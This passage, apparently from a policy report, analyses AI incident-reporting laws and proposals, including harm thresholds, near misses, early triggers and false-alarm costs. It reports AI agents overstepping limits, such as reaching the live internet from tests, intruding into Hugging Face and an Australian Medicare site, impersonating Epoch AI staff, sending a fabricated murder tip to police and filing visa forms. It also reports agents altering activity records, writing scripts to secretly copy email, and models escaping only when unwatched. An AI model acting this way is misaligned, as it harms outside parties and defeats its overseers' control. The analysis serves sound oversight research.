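Somalia and Ebola less clearly support the use of separate early notice. In both cases there was early notice, but the damage was still enormous because many of the people with money and staff waited for a declaration. Separate notice seems to help only if whoever receives it is able and expected to act. A state office that received an early report of stolen model weights would gain little if it filed the report and waited for casualties.

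The evidence is thin. These cases are famous partly because they went badly, and outbreaks that ended quietly after an early notice attract few inquiries. It is also impossible to observe the same disaster under different rules. The closest comparison is with Somalia's later droughts. *Drought-attributable mortality in Somalia, 2015–2024* found large numbers of excess deaths in two later crises, though far fewer than in 2010 to 2012, and describes a more proactive response in 2017 to 2019. But the droughts, the fighting and aid workers' access also differed, so the lower death toll cannot be attributed to the response alone.

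Nuclear engineers knew long before 2011 that reactor fuel overheats and melts without cooling, so the law could make a loss of power a reason to call the government. Researchers have much less experience of which early signs in an AI system lead to serious harm, so this advantage may not carry over to AI.

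## Does a harm threshold classify events too late?

In Somalia and West Africa, the formal declarations came months after the first warnings. Critics of the AI laws expect harm thresholds to cause the same kind of delay, and Arnold and Llerena make the fullest case. Their argument rests on four premises, some of them unstated:

1. Reports should reach an authority in time for someone to act on them or learn from them.
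2. An event meets a harm threshold only after it has harmed someone.
3. By then the chance to act has passed, or the public already knows what happened.
4. Developers can observe signs of trouble before the harm.

It follows that the trigger should come earlier. Each premise has exceptions, and these determine which events the argument covers.

### Reports that can wait

Some readers of incident reports can wait for proof of harm, such as a regulator preparing a fine. Wei and Heim also mention estimating risks for insurance policies and checking whether safety measures work, and a report is nearly as useful for those purposes after six months as after six days. The statute text on Counsel Stack requires California's emergency office to send its own report to the Legislature and the governor, who can also wait.

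But officials can hear of an event before anyone has proved the harm and still hold people accountable, since a short first notice can come before the full account. The slower uses also need a complete set of events. If an insurer wants to know how often AI agents escape from tests, and the law covers only the escapes that injured someone, the figure will be far too low however long the insurer waits.

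Arnold and Llerena think only a small group of the most severe incidents needs a rapid response, and that companies could report many others, including ones like the Hugging Face intrusion, on a more relaxed schedule. Their main complaint is that the law may never require companies to report such events at all, a problem that a shorter deadline would not fix.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote to advise the state before it passed its act, predicted that a reporting system would identify new sources of risk without regulators having to specify the harms in advance. It added that companies bear the cost of reporting only when something goes wrong, and that the law can require less documentation for less severe events. A closed list of events, most of them defined by injury, is poorly suited to finding new dangers, because a new kind of failure may injure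 nobody the first few times.

### Exceptions already in the laws

The laws do not rely only on harm thresholds. The three state acts cover some deception of the developer, and the EU's Code of Practice covers the theft of model weights. Gomez and colleagues also treat the EU's fundamental rights category as a partial exception, presumably because a company can infringe a person's rights before they suffer any loss.

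These exceptions are narrow. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* notes that California developers must publish a general assessment of catastrophic risk but need not report the specifics of any risk until harm has occurred. Earlier warnings to the state therefore depend on whistleblowers, and the act protects only an ambiguously defined group of employees. The article's claim about reporting overlooks the deception category, but it is accurate for stolen weights.

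The deception category can also cause delay. Arnold and Llerena point out that nobody may be able to tell whether a model deceived its developer, or whether the risk has increased, without the information that a report is supposed to provide. The developer may therefore have to wait for an analysis before it can classify an event, even though it no longer has to wait for an injury. In the Hugging Face case, the findings that agents had tried to alter records of their activity came out more than five weeks after OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion.

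### What outsiders know after the harm

Arnold and Llerena argue that reports required by a law covering only deaths and massive damage would give the government and the public no new information. That is mostly true of visible disasters, though a government that already knows sixty people are in hospital may not know why they are there.

Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous combination of medicines, and patients in several cities start having seizures. Their doctors suspect a contaminated drug. Only the developer can see from its logs what the patients have in common, so its report would be valuable even after a hundred cases. In a similar case, according to The Decoder, Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

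A late report can therefore still be useful, but a harm threshold works badly because of the same gap in knowledge. Gomez and colleagues call this gap *detection asymmetry*. Developers are almost the only people who can see a hazard early, and they have the least incentive to report it. The people who could assess the harm cannot see the event that caused it. In the seizure example, the developer has thousands of conversations about medicines but doesn't know that anyone has fallen ill, so it cannot tell whether it has passed a casualty threshold. The hospitals can count the casualties but don't know that a model was involved.

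The Future Society reports that confidentiality clauses typically stop developers and the companies that use their models from seeing each other's data, so each can plausibly claim that the harm began elsewhere. An early trigger avoids part of this problem because it can depend entirely on what the developer can observe.

There may still be time to act after the first harm. When forty people fall ill at the Riverside water plant, other plants may be running the same dosing agent, and a report about Riverside could warn them. Most AI systems run in many places at once, so a report after the first harm will often come before the next one. But it comes too late to help the first victims, or to prevent a harm so large or fast that there is no useful chance to act afterwards.

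### Signs that nobody has noticed

An early trigger helps only if someone notices the early sign. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described low-harm actions that its models had taken on other organisations' websites. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* identifies one of the models as Claude Haiku 4.5, which sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about a murder.

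According to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026), the model submitted the tip on 18 July. Anthropic found it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, so detection took 72 of the 81 days. A law that covered every unintended action and required a report within 72 hours of awareness would have brought the report forward by only six days.

Another model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used that. In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) reports that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, none of which the department processed. According to a White House statement quoted by NDTV Profit, Anthropic had discovered the incidents in late September,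 before disclosing them on the day of the statement.

Anthropic found most of these cases by searching for them. In July it began reviewing transcripts of its cybersecurity tests, and it later extended the search to other tests in which a model could have reached the internet. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that by September the company had scanned about 481 million transcripts and identified four cybersecurity evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet. The same outside partner had built all four.

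After Anthropic's disclosure, a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. As Hoefer describes it, the demand has no harm threshold, so it removes nearly all the delay that a definition can cause. But a company can disclose only what it has discovered, so the demand would not have shortened the 72 days in which Anthropic did not know about the tip.

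People use a definition to classify events they already know about. Gomez and colleagues therefore left the speed of detection out of their escalation criteria, treating it as a property of the monitoring system, not of the incident.

Some early signs are visible, however. If a developer knows that intruders have copied its weights, only a duty to report the theft is missing. The OpenAI team that noticed the agents' messages in May did not understand their importance, so it is unclear whether such a duty would have helped.

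### Three patterns of casualties

The delay a threshold adds depends on how the harm develops. In the cases below, the developer learns of every casualty, and of its model's role, on the day the casualty occurs. This assumption is unrealistic, but it separates delay caused by the legal definition from delay caused by poor detection.

Suppose someone spreads a disease with expert-level help from a frontier model, and everyone who catches it becomes seriously ill. There is one casualty on day 0 and the total doubles every three days, so after *t* days it is 2^(*t*/3). The total passes the threshold of 50 when *t* = 3 × log₂ 50, or about day 17. Brookings notes that California normally allows 15 days to report, so the report could come as late as day 32, when there would be about 1,600 casualties.

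| Trigger | Time allowed | Day of report | Casualties by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 casualties | 15 days | 32 | About 1,600 |
| More than 50 casualties | 72 hours | 20 | About 100 |
| More than 50 casualties | 24 hours | 18 | 64 |
| First casualty | 15 days | 15 | 32 |
| First casualty | 10 days | 10 | 10 |
| First casualty | 72 hours | 3 | 2 |

The figure of 1,600 is a worst case, because the states' 24-hour deadline for imminent danger covers a growing outbreak. A developer that met that deadline would report on day 18, at 64 casualties. But the 24 hours start only after the event passes the threshold, so the shorter deadline does not reduce the delay that the threshold causes.

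The 15-day reporting deadline is more dangerous than the threshold when harm spreads quickly. The threshold is reached at about 50 casualties whatever the speed, but the total keeps growing until the report is due. If casualties doubled every three days, the total would grow 32-fold in those 15 days. If they doubled every day, it would pass 50 in less than six days and reach about 1.6 million 15 days later. If they doubled every week, it would take about 40 days to reach 50 and would be roughly 220 when the report was due.

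These numbers show only what an early report makes possible. If the authority can stop the spread within a week of a report, reporting on day 3 limits the total to about 10, reporting on day 18 to about 320, and reporting on day 32 to about 8,200.

If a model acting without human oversight attacks a chemical plant and the resulting leak seriously injures 60 workers at once, the event passes a threshold of more than 50 serious injuries at the same moment it would pass a threshold of one. The only delay is the reporting deadline, and a lower threshold would not classify the event any sooner.

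An earlier report would have to be about something other than casualties. If the model had tried the same attack a week before and failed, a duty to report near misses could have given the plant several days' notice. If there was no such sign, no reporting rule could have protected the 60 workers. The Future Society similarly argues that detecting serious incidents and then responding may be inadequate, however quickly people identify them. Protection against this kind of event has to come mainly from safeguards in place before the model runs, although a report could still help other plants.

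If a model seriously injures one person on day 0 and another every seven days, the 51st injury, which crosses the threshold, comes on day 350. Under California's 15-day deadline, the report is due on day 365, when 53 people have been injured. The threshold causes 350 days of that delay. A report three days after the first injury could prevent up to 52 of the 53 injuries.

The state laws might never require anyone to report these injuries, because the injuries probably don't form "a single incident". A lower threshold would remove the delay only if people could tell that the model caused the first injury, and often they couldn't. For example, if ten people a week already suffer the same kind of injury from other causes and the model adds one, the extra injury would be hard to trace to the model.

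If the injuries are independent, the weekly count typically differs from its average by about √10, or just over three, so one extra case would not stand out in any single week. Over *n* weeks the model adds *n* cases, while chance variation in the total is about √(10*n*). The extra cases reach twice that variation when *n* = 2√(10*n*), which gives *n* = 40. Noticing the increase with reasonable confidence would therefore take about 40 weeks, and a law that required a report at that point would trigger it only about ten weeks earlier than the casualty threshold.

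### Definition or monitoring

The argument that a harm threshold classifies events too late is strongest when a developer knows about a danger before the harm occurs or while it is still growing. It is weak for sudden events with no warning signs. For slow harms, the threshold does delay classification, but the proposed remedy is often wrong.

| Event | Main source of delay | What would shorten it |
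|---|---|---|
| Known theft of model weights | The law waits for an injury | Earlier trigger |
| Outbreak with a known link to a model | Threshold, then deadline | Lower threshold and shorter deadline |
| Sudden injury of 60 people, no warning signs | Deadline | Shorter deadline |
| One injury a week, cause obvious each time | Threshold | Lower threshold or a rule for adding cases together |
| One injury a week, cause hidden among similar cases | Detection | Better monitoring and shared data |
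| False tip to the police | Detection | Better monitoring |
| Agents' messages at OpenAI in May | Staff did not grasp what the messages meant | Better internal escalation, and perhaps an earlier trigger |

The theft of model weights is the clearest case for changing the definition, because the developer may be unable to detect any harm that follows. Gomez and colleagues set three conditions that together justify escalating an event before any harm occurs: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and the resulting harm. A theft usually meets the third condition and often the first. Whether severe harm is likely depends on who has the weights, which the developer may not know.

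That uncertainty would be a good reason to hesitate before asking several governments to intervene, which is the decision these conditions are meant to guide. It matters less for a short confidential notice to one office, though even short notices become a burden if most are false alarms. The Future Society records a related objection, that precautionary rules are burdensome, speculative and politically hard to sustain. This objection is stronger against a duty to predict incidents than against a duty to report a theft that has already happened.

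A definition that listed unauthorised communication between agents might also have helped at OpenAI in May, because the team that saw the messages would have had a reason to report them to the company's lawyers, even without understanding them.

Reducing the remaining delays requires closer monitoring. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wants the state to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another company's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This requirement would cover an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, but not the false police tip, which the model sent without bypassing any security control.

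GovAI proposes changes to both the definition of incidents and their detection. It would extend reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. To improve detection, it recommends more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something, and rules about which data developers must keep. With reliable attribution, Hugging Face could have called OpenAI directly. Data retention matters because searches often happen late. In late September, Anthropic found a tip that its model had sent in mid-July, which would have been impossible if it had deleted its transcripts after sixty days.

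Developers can't do all the monitoring. Sidhu and colleagues argue that comprehensive detection needs several kinds of observer, because no single observer can see every sign of harm. They also argue that AI has no widely adopted system for tracking near misses. In the example with ten unrelated injuries a week, hospital records would be at least as useful as the developer's logs.

A wider definition alone would also favour companies that don't look for incidents. Anthropic searched its records, published what it found and drew a public warning from the White House. A developer that had never read its transcripts would have had nothing to disclose.

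## Triggers that do not wait for harm

Several American proposals from 2026 would require developers to report before anyone is hurt. They use four kinds of trigger: listed events that must be reported whatever the outcome, near misses, evidence that a risk has increased, and any information that would change an authority's view of the risk. A list takes little judgement to apply, but it covers only the dangers its drafters thought of. Triggers based on risk or information can cover unforeseen dangers, but they give developers more room to decide that nothing reportable has happened.

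### Listed events

The simplest reform is to delete the words about injury from the definition that California, New York and Illinois share. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, did roughly this in the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill of July 2026. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), a critical safety incident would include "unauthorized access to or exfiltration of model weights" and loss of control, whether or not anyone is hurt. Deception of the developer would still count only if it demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

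The "unauthorized access" wording works best for the theft of weights. A developer that discovered on 1 March that intruders had copied its model would have to report by 4 March, since the bill allows 72 hours. Under the state laws, it might have to report months later or not at all. But the wording also covers an engineer who opens a folder of weights with an expired permission and copies nothing.

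Loss of control is harder to recognise. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, interprets the term to include any model that breaks out of its test environment, and urges the sponsors to say so in the text. Without a definition, a developer could argue, as OpenAI's witness suggested in California, that an agent still pursuing its task is under control.

In October 2026 three federal agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA, published a more careful definition in voluntary guidance on "SI control incidents". SI is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that these are events in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits its operator has set. The agencies'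 examples include unauthorised messages to outsiders, so the false murder tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police would probably count.

The agencies' definition excludes actions that an attacker caused. If a criminal hides text in an email that makes an AI office assistant forward customers' files, the agencies treat the assistant as following instructions, although its operator has lost control of it in the ordinary sense. In the TechRadar article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga calls this a blind spot. Existing rules on cyberattacks may require a report of such an event anyway, so the gap is probably smaller than it looks.

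The longest list is in the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill by Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Developers of models that the Secretary of Commerce designates would have seven days to report after they know, or reasonably believe, that any of the following has occurred:

- behaviour suggesting that a model is trying to evade oversight, deceive evaluators or operators, get round safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to systems
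- theft of weights, an attempted theft with a credible prospect of success, or a model's own attempt to copy its weights out
- capabilities that could materially help cyberattacks on important software or infrastructure
- a model's unprompted ability to speed up or automate AI research, with possibly serious effects on security
- capabilities that could help people obtain chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that would otherwise be beyond them.

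The bill exempts behaviour that a developer deliberately elicited in a test, but only if that behaviour does not indicate how the model would act in use. California's exemption has no such condition.

The first item in Moran's bill, attempts to gain unauthorised access to systems, might have covered the early signs at OpenAI, where a team noticed in late May that agents had gained forbidden internet access. If the bill had been in force and had covered the model, and if someone had connected the observation with the law, OpenAI might have owed a report in early June, about five weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

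The weapons item covers the hypothetical gas attacker with no training in chemistry. A developer that saw his conversations would have to report before he released anything, whether he went on to injure 49 people or 51. But the last three items describe abilities, which do not occur on a particular day. Once a developer has reported that its model can help novices make a toxic gas, it is unclear whether another report is required for the next user or the next, slightly better model. Read literally, the item on cyberattacks could require a report for every new frontier model.

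The WHO's list of diseases that countries must always report avoids this problem because a laboratory can confirm a case of smallpox. Stolen weights are similar in that access logs can usually establish a theft. Loss of control and dangerous capabilities take more interpretation to identify, even when they are on a list.

A list of triggers also has to cover the right stages of a model's life. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) argues that frontier AI is a "security-critical" sector like nuclear power and aviation, and proposes a mandatory regime for incidents after deployment. But the prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never deployed, so Zaheed Kara's GovAI brief of September 2026 also covers earlier stages.

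### Near misses

Aviation has treated near misses as reportable events for decades. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets standards for air travel, defines a "serious incident" as one whose circumstances indicate a high probability of an accident. Examples of these near misses include two aircraft that avoid a collision only because a pilot swerves, a take-off from a closed runway, and fuel so low that the crew declares an emergency. The EU AI Act uses the same term only for incidents that lead to harm.

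In the United States, airlines must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, of accidents and of listed events such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls. With the list, pilots do not have to estimate the probability of a crash, because engineers already know which failures tend to precede one.

Kara wants mandatory AI reporting to include near misses as well. Hoefer explains that an accident reveals a failure that happened once, while a collection of near misses can reveal a failure that almost happens repeatedly and the safeguards that stop it.

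The October guidance defines a control near miss as an event that presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident. An event that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November fits this definition well. According to the Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. Nobody lost any data, and the event would probably not be reportable under the state laws.

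"Reasonably foreseeable" can also cover far too much. The same guidance advises companies to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigured systems frequently. If so, every misconfigured server in a training run creates a foreseeable risk of a control incident, and a large developer could have hundreds of near misses in a week. This breadth does little harm in voluntary guidance, but a law would need narrower wording.

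Moran's near-miss clause is much narrower. It covers an incident of a listed type that was reasonably likely and would have posed a serious risk, but that "was prevented only because of circumstances unrelated to the safeguards" of the developer. One of the bill's examples is a user who lacked the ability or intent to do harm. If a student obtained workable instructions for a nerve agent out of curiosity and then deleted them, the developer would have to report it, because its safeguards failed and only the student's good intentions prevented an attack.

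The clause would not cover the incident at the Hillside water plant, where an operator smelled the chlorine and closed the outlet in time. Only luck prevented harm, but because dosing errors are not on the bill's list, engineers at Riverside would get no warning. The clause also leaves out every case in which the developer's safeguards worked at the last moment. In aviation, by contrast, a near collision counts even if the aircraft's warning system prevented the crash, partly because investigators want to know how often aircraft depend on that system.

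Some near misses happen at companies that these proposals barely cover. In October 2026 an evaluation firm, Trajectory Labs, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes how the agents searched for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, probed it for weaknesses and impersonated its staff. When the firm redirected them to a local copy, they recognised the copy and returned to the real site twice. Both organisations published accounts voluntarily. Moran's bill puts the reporting duty on whoever developed or substantially modified the model, and that company might know nothing about a test by an outside firm.

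No provider monitors a model that someone has downloaded and runs on their own computer. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. An early trigger for such models would have to apply to the companies that build or run agents with them, or rely on reports from victims.

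### Evidence of increased risk

The state laws already use increased risk as one condition for reporting deception. The FRONTIER Act would go further by also requiring large frontier developers to report "catastrophic risk arising from their models, including internal use", even without an incident. To qualify as large, a developer must have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years.

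A trigger that does not wait for harm would cover a case in which a developer finds, before release, that its model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. Mass casualties are a foreseeable risk even though nobody has stolen anything and the model has not escaped control.

In 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. A trigger that requires evidence that 50 people might die would probably not cover this breach, because few people would see it as evidence of that. The trigger still has a casualty threshold, but applies it to predicted harm instead of actual harm. New York's original 2025 text required only evidence of an *increased* risk, so it would have been easier to satisfy.

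A trigger that depends on an increase in risk also misses old dangers that someone has just discovered. Suppose a developer writes a better test and learns that a model it released two years ago could have helped novices with nerve agents all along. The risk has not increased, but an official would still want to know.

### Information that would change an authority's view

Arnold and Llerena propose that reporting should depend on which information is "most likely to update the government or public's understanding of risks". They suggest reporting anything unexpected, signs of advanced ability in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. Theft, loss of control or deception would still be enough to require a report, but would no longer be necessary.

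A simple calculation shows what this trigger selects. Suppose officials think there is a 10 percent chance that a new type of agent has a tendency to break out of tests. If it has the tendency, a month of testing will produce a breakout 80 percent of the time. If it does not, a breakout will still happen by accident 5 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the agent has the tendency after one breakout is

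(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.64.

A breakout in the following month raises the probability from 64 to about 97 percent, and one in the third month raises it to more than 99 percent. The first report changes the officials' estimate by 54 percentage points, the second by 33 and the third by about 3. A trigger based purely on information would therefore require the early reports but stop requiring the later ones. Arnold and Llerena accept this, since some events will matter less once people understand them.

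The discovery about the two-year-old model would clearly be reportable. In principle, so would the messages that OpenAI's agents left for one another in May, but a developer might have decided that they showed nothing new. A few months before the Hugging Face intrusion, the research organisation METR had reported that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. The developer has to guess what officials know and what would surprise them. Companies face a similar task under the SEC's materiality test, but they have decades of court decisions to guide them.

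This trigger is also poorly suited to emergencies. After two thefts of model weights in a year, officials would learn little from a third about whether weights can be stolen, but they would still need to hear of it at once. It makes sense to add events to a list of reportable incidents because officials would learn from them, but that test should not replace the list.

### Where the proposals stand

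| Proposal | What developers would report before harm | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Listed behaviour, theft and capabilities; some near misses | 7 days | Introduced on 25 June 2026; referred to a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Theft of weights, loss of control, catastrophic risk | 72 hours for incidents | Introduced in July 2026; in House committees |
| Guidance from three federal agencies | Control incidents and near misses | None | Published on 16 October 2026; voluntary |
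| California's recommendations | A wider range of safety incidents | 48 hours for critical safety incidents | Published on 18 November 2026; not yet law |

LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) records no amendments to Moran's bill, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the other bill as pending. Both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. Moran also sponsored an AI Kill Switch Act with the Democrat Ted Lieu. It would require incident reports and a means of shutting models down, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). On 30 November, Fischer and Presta wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that no federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts, and that no breakout had clearly met the states' definition.

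California may move sooner. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends expanding incident reporting, and *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (CalMatters) adds that the reporting deadline for critical safety incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. Legislators can propose bills from 7 December. Newsom wants them to act before he leaves office because he expects the next administration to take five or six months longer (KALW, *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office*, 2026).

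The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on incident reporting, and its sponsors list the three state laws among its targets. *Congress moves at tech pace* warns that if a court struck down the federal duties, the ban on state rules might survive, leaving no reporting duty.

The proposals from GovAI and the Institute for Law & AI remain advice to lawmakers, as does OpenAI's request in August, quoted by Engadget, that the California act "be amended to expand safeguards". *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report on implementing the act, describes a difficulty they all face: AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench the wrong policy, but waiting leaves people exposed.

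### The cost of false alarms

The main objection to early triggers is that most reports will be about events that are not dangerous. Suppose developers notice 1,000 unusual events a year, of which 10 are dangerous, and a trigger covers 90 percent of the dangerous events and 10 percent of the rest. The authority receives 9 reports of dangerous events and 99 reports of other events, so only one report in twelve is about a dangerous event. One dangerous event goes unreported.

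Even a fairly accurate trigger can produce mostly false alarms, because harmless events are so much more common than dangerous ones. Reducing false alarms increases the share of useful reports more than catching the last dangerous event does. If the trigger covered only 2 percent of about 1,000 harmless events, it would produce about 20 false reports, and nearly a third of all reports would involve dangerous events.

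An early trigger can still be more useful than a harm threshold when few of its reports are true. Suppose a harm threshold would cover two of the 10 dangerous events and no harmless ones. The early trigger finds nine, but it also produces 99 false alarms, or about 14 for each of the seven additional dangerous events. If false alarms tired officials so much that they overlooked three quarters of the dangerous reports, they would still notice slightly more than two a year on average. The harm threshold could be better if false alarms also made officials slower to act on the reports they did notice.

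The burden depends on the number of reports. If each takes an official two days to check, 108 reports a year would occupy about one full-time employee. The Mitiga executive counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that four leading developers disclosed between July and October 2026, and more than 80 when he adds other documented cases. A rate of 80 in four months is only about 240 a year. Near misses could be far more numerous. One medical estimate gives 300 near misses for every harmful event, and at that ratio a single office could face tens of thousands of reports.

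Penalties can make the noise worse. Moran's bill allows a fine of up to $2 million for each day of a violation. If a report costs $20,000 to prepare, and an omission would certainly be discovered and bring the full fine for one day, a company saves money on average by reporting whenever it thinks there is more than a 1 percent chance that the law requires it. If only one omission in ten were discovered, the threshold would be 10 percent. A company that reasons this way will report many events that its own staff consider harmless.

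Such reports may also contain very little. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the FRONTIER Act requires only the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether internal use was involved, and leaves the rest to later regulation. A one-paragraph report can meet those requirements without giving readers any useful information.

Companies also have good reasons to be guarded in their reports. Hoefer points out that a candid report lists what failed, and what the engineers knew and when, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor wants. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion in November, although the state's emergency office had said that the company did not have to report it. A law firm's article in the National Law Review advises companies to have lawyers direct their investigations where appropriate, so that legal privilege can protect the findings. This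 is ordinary legal advice, but it tends to keep the most useful material from the authority.

The most serious objection is that requiring a company to report what it finds gives it a reason not to look. *Congress moves at tech pace* extends this objection to model training. If every escape from a test leads to a federal report, a developer has a strong incentive to train its models not to escape. That training may produce a model that never tries to escape, or one that tries only when nobody is watching. Either would reduce the number of reports, so officials could not tell from the count which kind of model the developer had.

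### Short notices and two thresholds

Arnold and Llerena answer the objection about workload with staged reports, in which a simple notice comes first and details follow once the event is over or when officials ask. Suppose each of the 108 notices takes an hour to read, and officials request full accounts of 20 events, each needing five days' work. The total is about 114 working days, compared with 540 if every event required a full account.

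A short notice also suits a company that is still investigating. OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare intrusion a month after discovering it, by writing to a general public inbox. Fischer and Presta report that the company apologised and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. The Mitiga executive puts the time from intrusion to notification at 84 days. A duty to send a notice within 72 hours of discovery would have shortened that by about four weeks, and the rest was detection delay.

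Short notices work only if someone can demand the details they leave out. In October 2023 a robotaxi operated by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her along the road. Cruise's first reports to the US road safety regulator omitted the dragging, and the company later agreed to a $1.5 million penalty. Moran's bill would let the Secretary of Commerce demand records and testimony, whereas the FRONTIER Act, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, contains no investigative powers. In the EU, the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face insufficient and opened an investigation. Kara would go further and require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.

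Another way to limit the burden is to set two thresholds, with quick reports for serious events and slower ones for the rest. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator, has done this since 2021. Its order covers crashes in which an automated driving system, or a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed, was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Under the version that took effect in June 2025, companies have five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an air bag or involves a pedestrian or cyclist. They report less serious crashes of automated vehicles monthly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000.

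In the first ten months, companies reported 130 crashes of automated vehicles and 392 of cars with driver assistance, or about 52 a month in all. Nobody was hurt in 108 of the 130 automated crashes, so a regulator can evidently handle many reports of minor events. The crash-reporting order is not an early trigger, because near misses do not count. But it avoids one of the main causes of classification delay, because the company only has to determine whether the software was on, not whether it caused the crash. An AI law could similarly base reporting on whether an agent was running on a system when someone broke into it, and leave the question of cause for later.

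Uneven monitoring also affects the NHTSA figures. Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 driver-assistance crashes, partly because its cars send data to the company automatically. A manufacturer that learns of crashes only from its customers will have fewer to report.

### Summaries, protection and revision

Periodic summaries suit common events and the capabilities on Moran's list, which have no particular date. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies aggregate and anonymise such reports, so that nobody suffers for finding problems. California's act already requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Summaries are slow but can still arrive in time. OpenAI's team saw the first signs in late May, and a quarterly summary that mentioned them, sent on 30 June, would have reached officials eleven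 days before the agents entered Hugging Face's servers.

Legal protection is meant to make it safe for companies to report candidly. Kara recommends trying "safe harbor" arrangements, which shield a company that reports early from some consequences. Under a strong version in Moran's bill, nobody could use a report, or material a company created solely to prepare it, as evidence against that company in court. This would not protect the underlying conduct, so a victim could still sue using the model's logs, which exist whether or not the company reports.

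The bill's protection may also be too broad because governments could not use the information "to regulate" the developer that supplied it. If ten reports revealed the same weakness in one company's test environments, an agency might be unable to rely on them when ordering that company to fix it. An exception lets officials act against risks to national security or public safety, but a court could read it narrowly, or so widely that little protection remained. The aviation model is more limited, mainly protecting people who report promptly and voluntarily from punishment for what they disclose.

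Protection removes a reason to hide problems but doesn't encourage anyone to search for them. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty to report depends on risk assessments with no minimum standard, companies will do fewer or weaker assessments. A duty to monitor would address this more directly, and OpenAI's request for mandatory monitoring during training and evaluation would partly create one. A law could also require developers to report how much they searched. An authority would interpret two companies' incident counts very differently if it knew that one had scanned 481 million transcripts and the other had scanned none.

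Any list of events written in 2026 will soon be out of date, so most reformers want officials to be able to change it. Moran's bill gives the Secretary of Commerce power to add events by regulation but not to remove them, although Arnold and Llerena expect some events to stop being informative. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise, but not lower, the thresholds of computing power and spending that decide which developers it covers. If developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power, officials could not extend the duty to those developers without a new law. *Congress moves at tech pace* recommends letting officials lower the thresholds but not raise them.

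NHTSA has amended its crash-reporting order three times since 2021. The 2025 version extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to the current five. A power to revise the definition of a serious AI incident could also be used to weaken it, especially if the companies that must report are the main source of advice on what to change.
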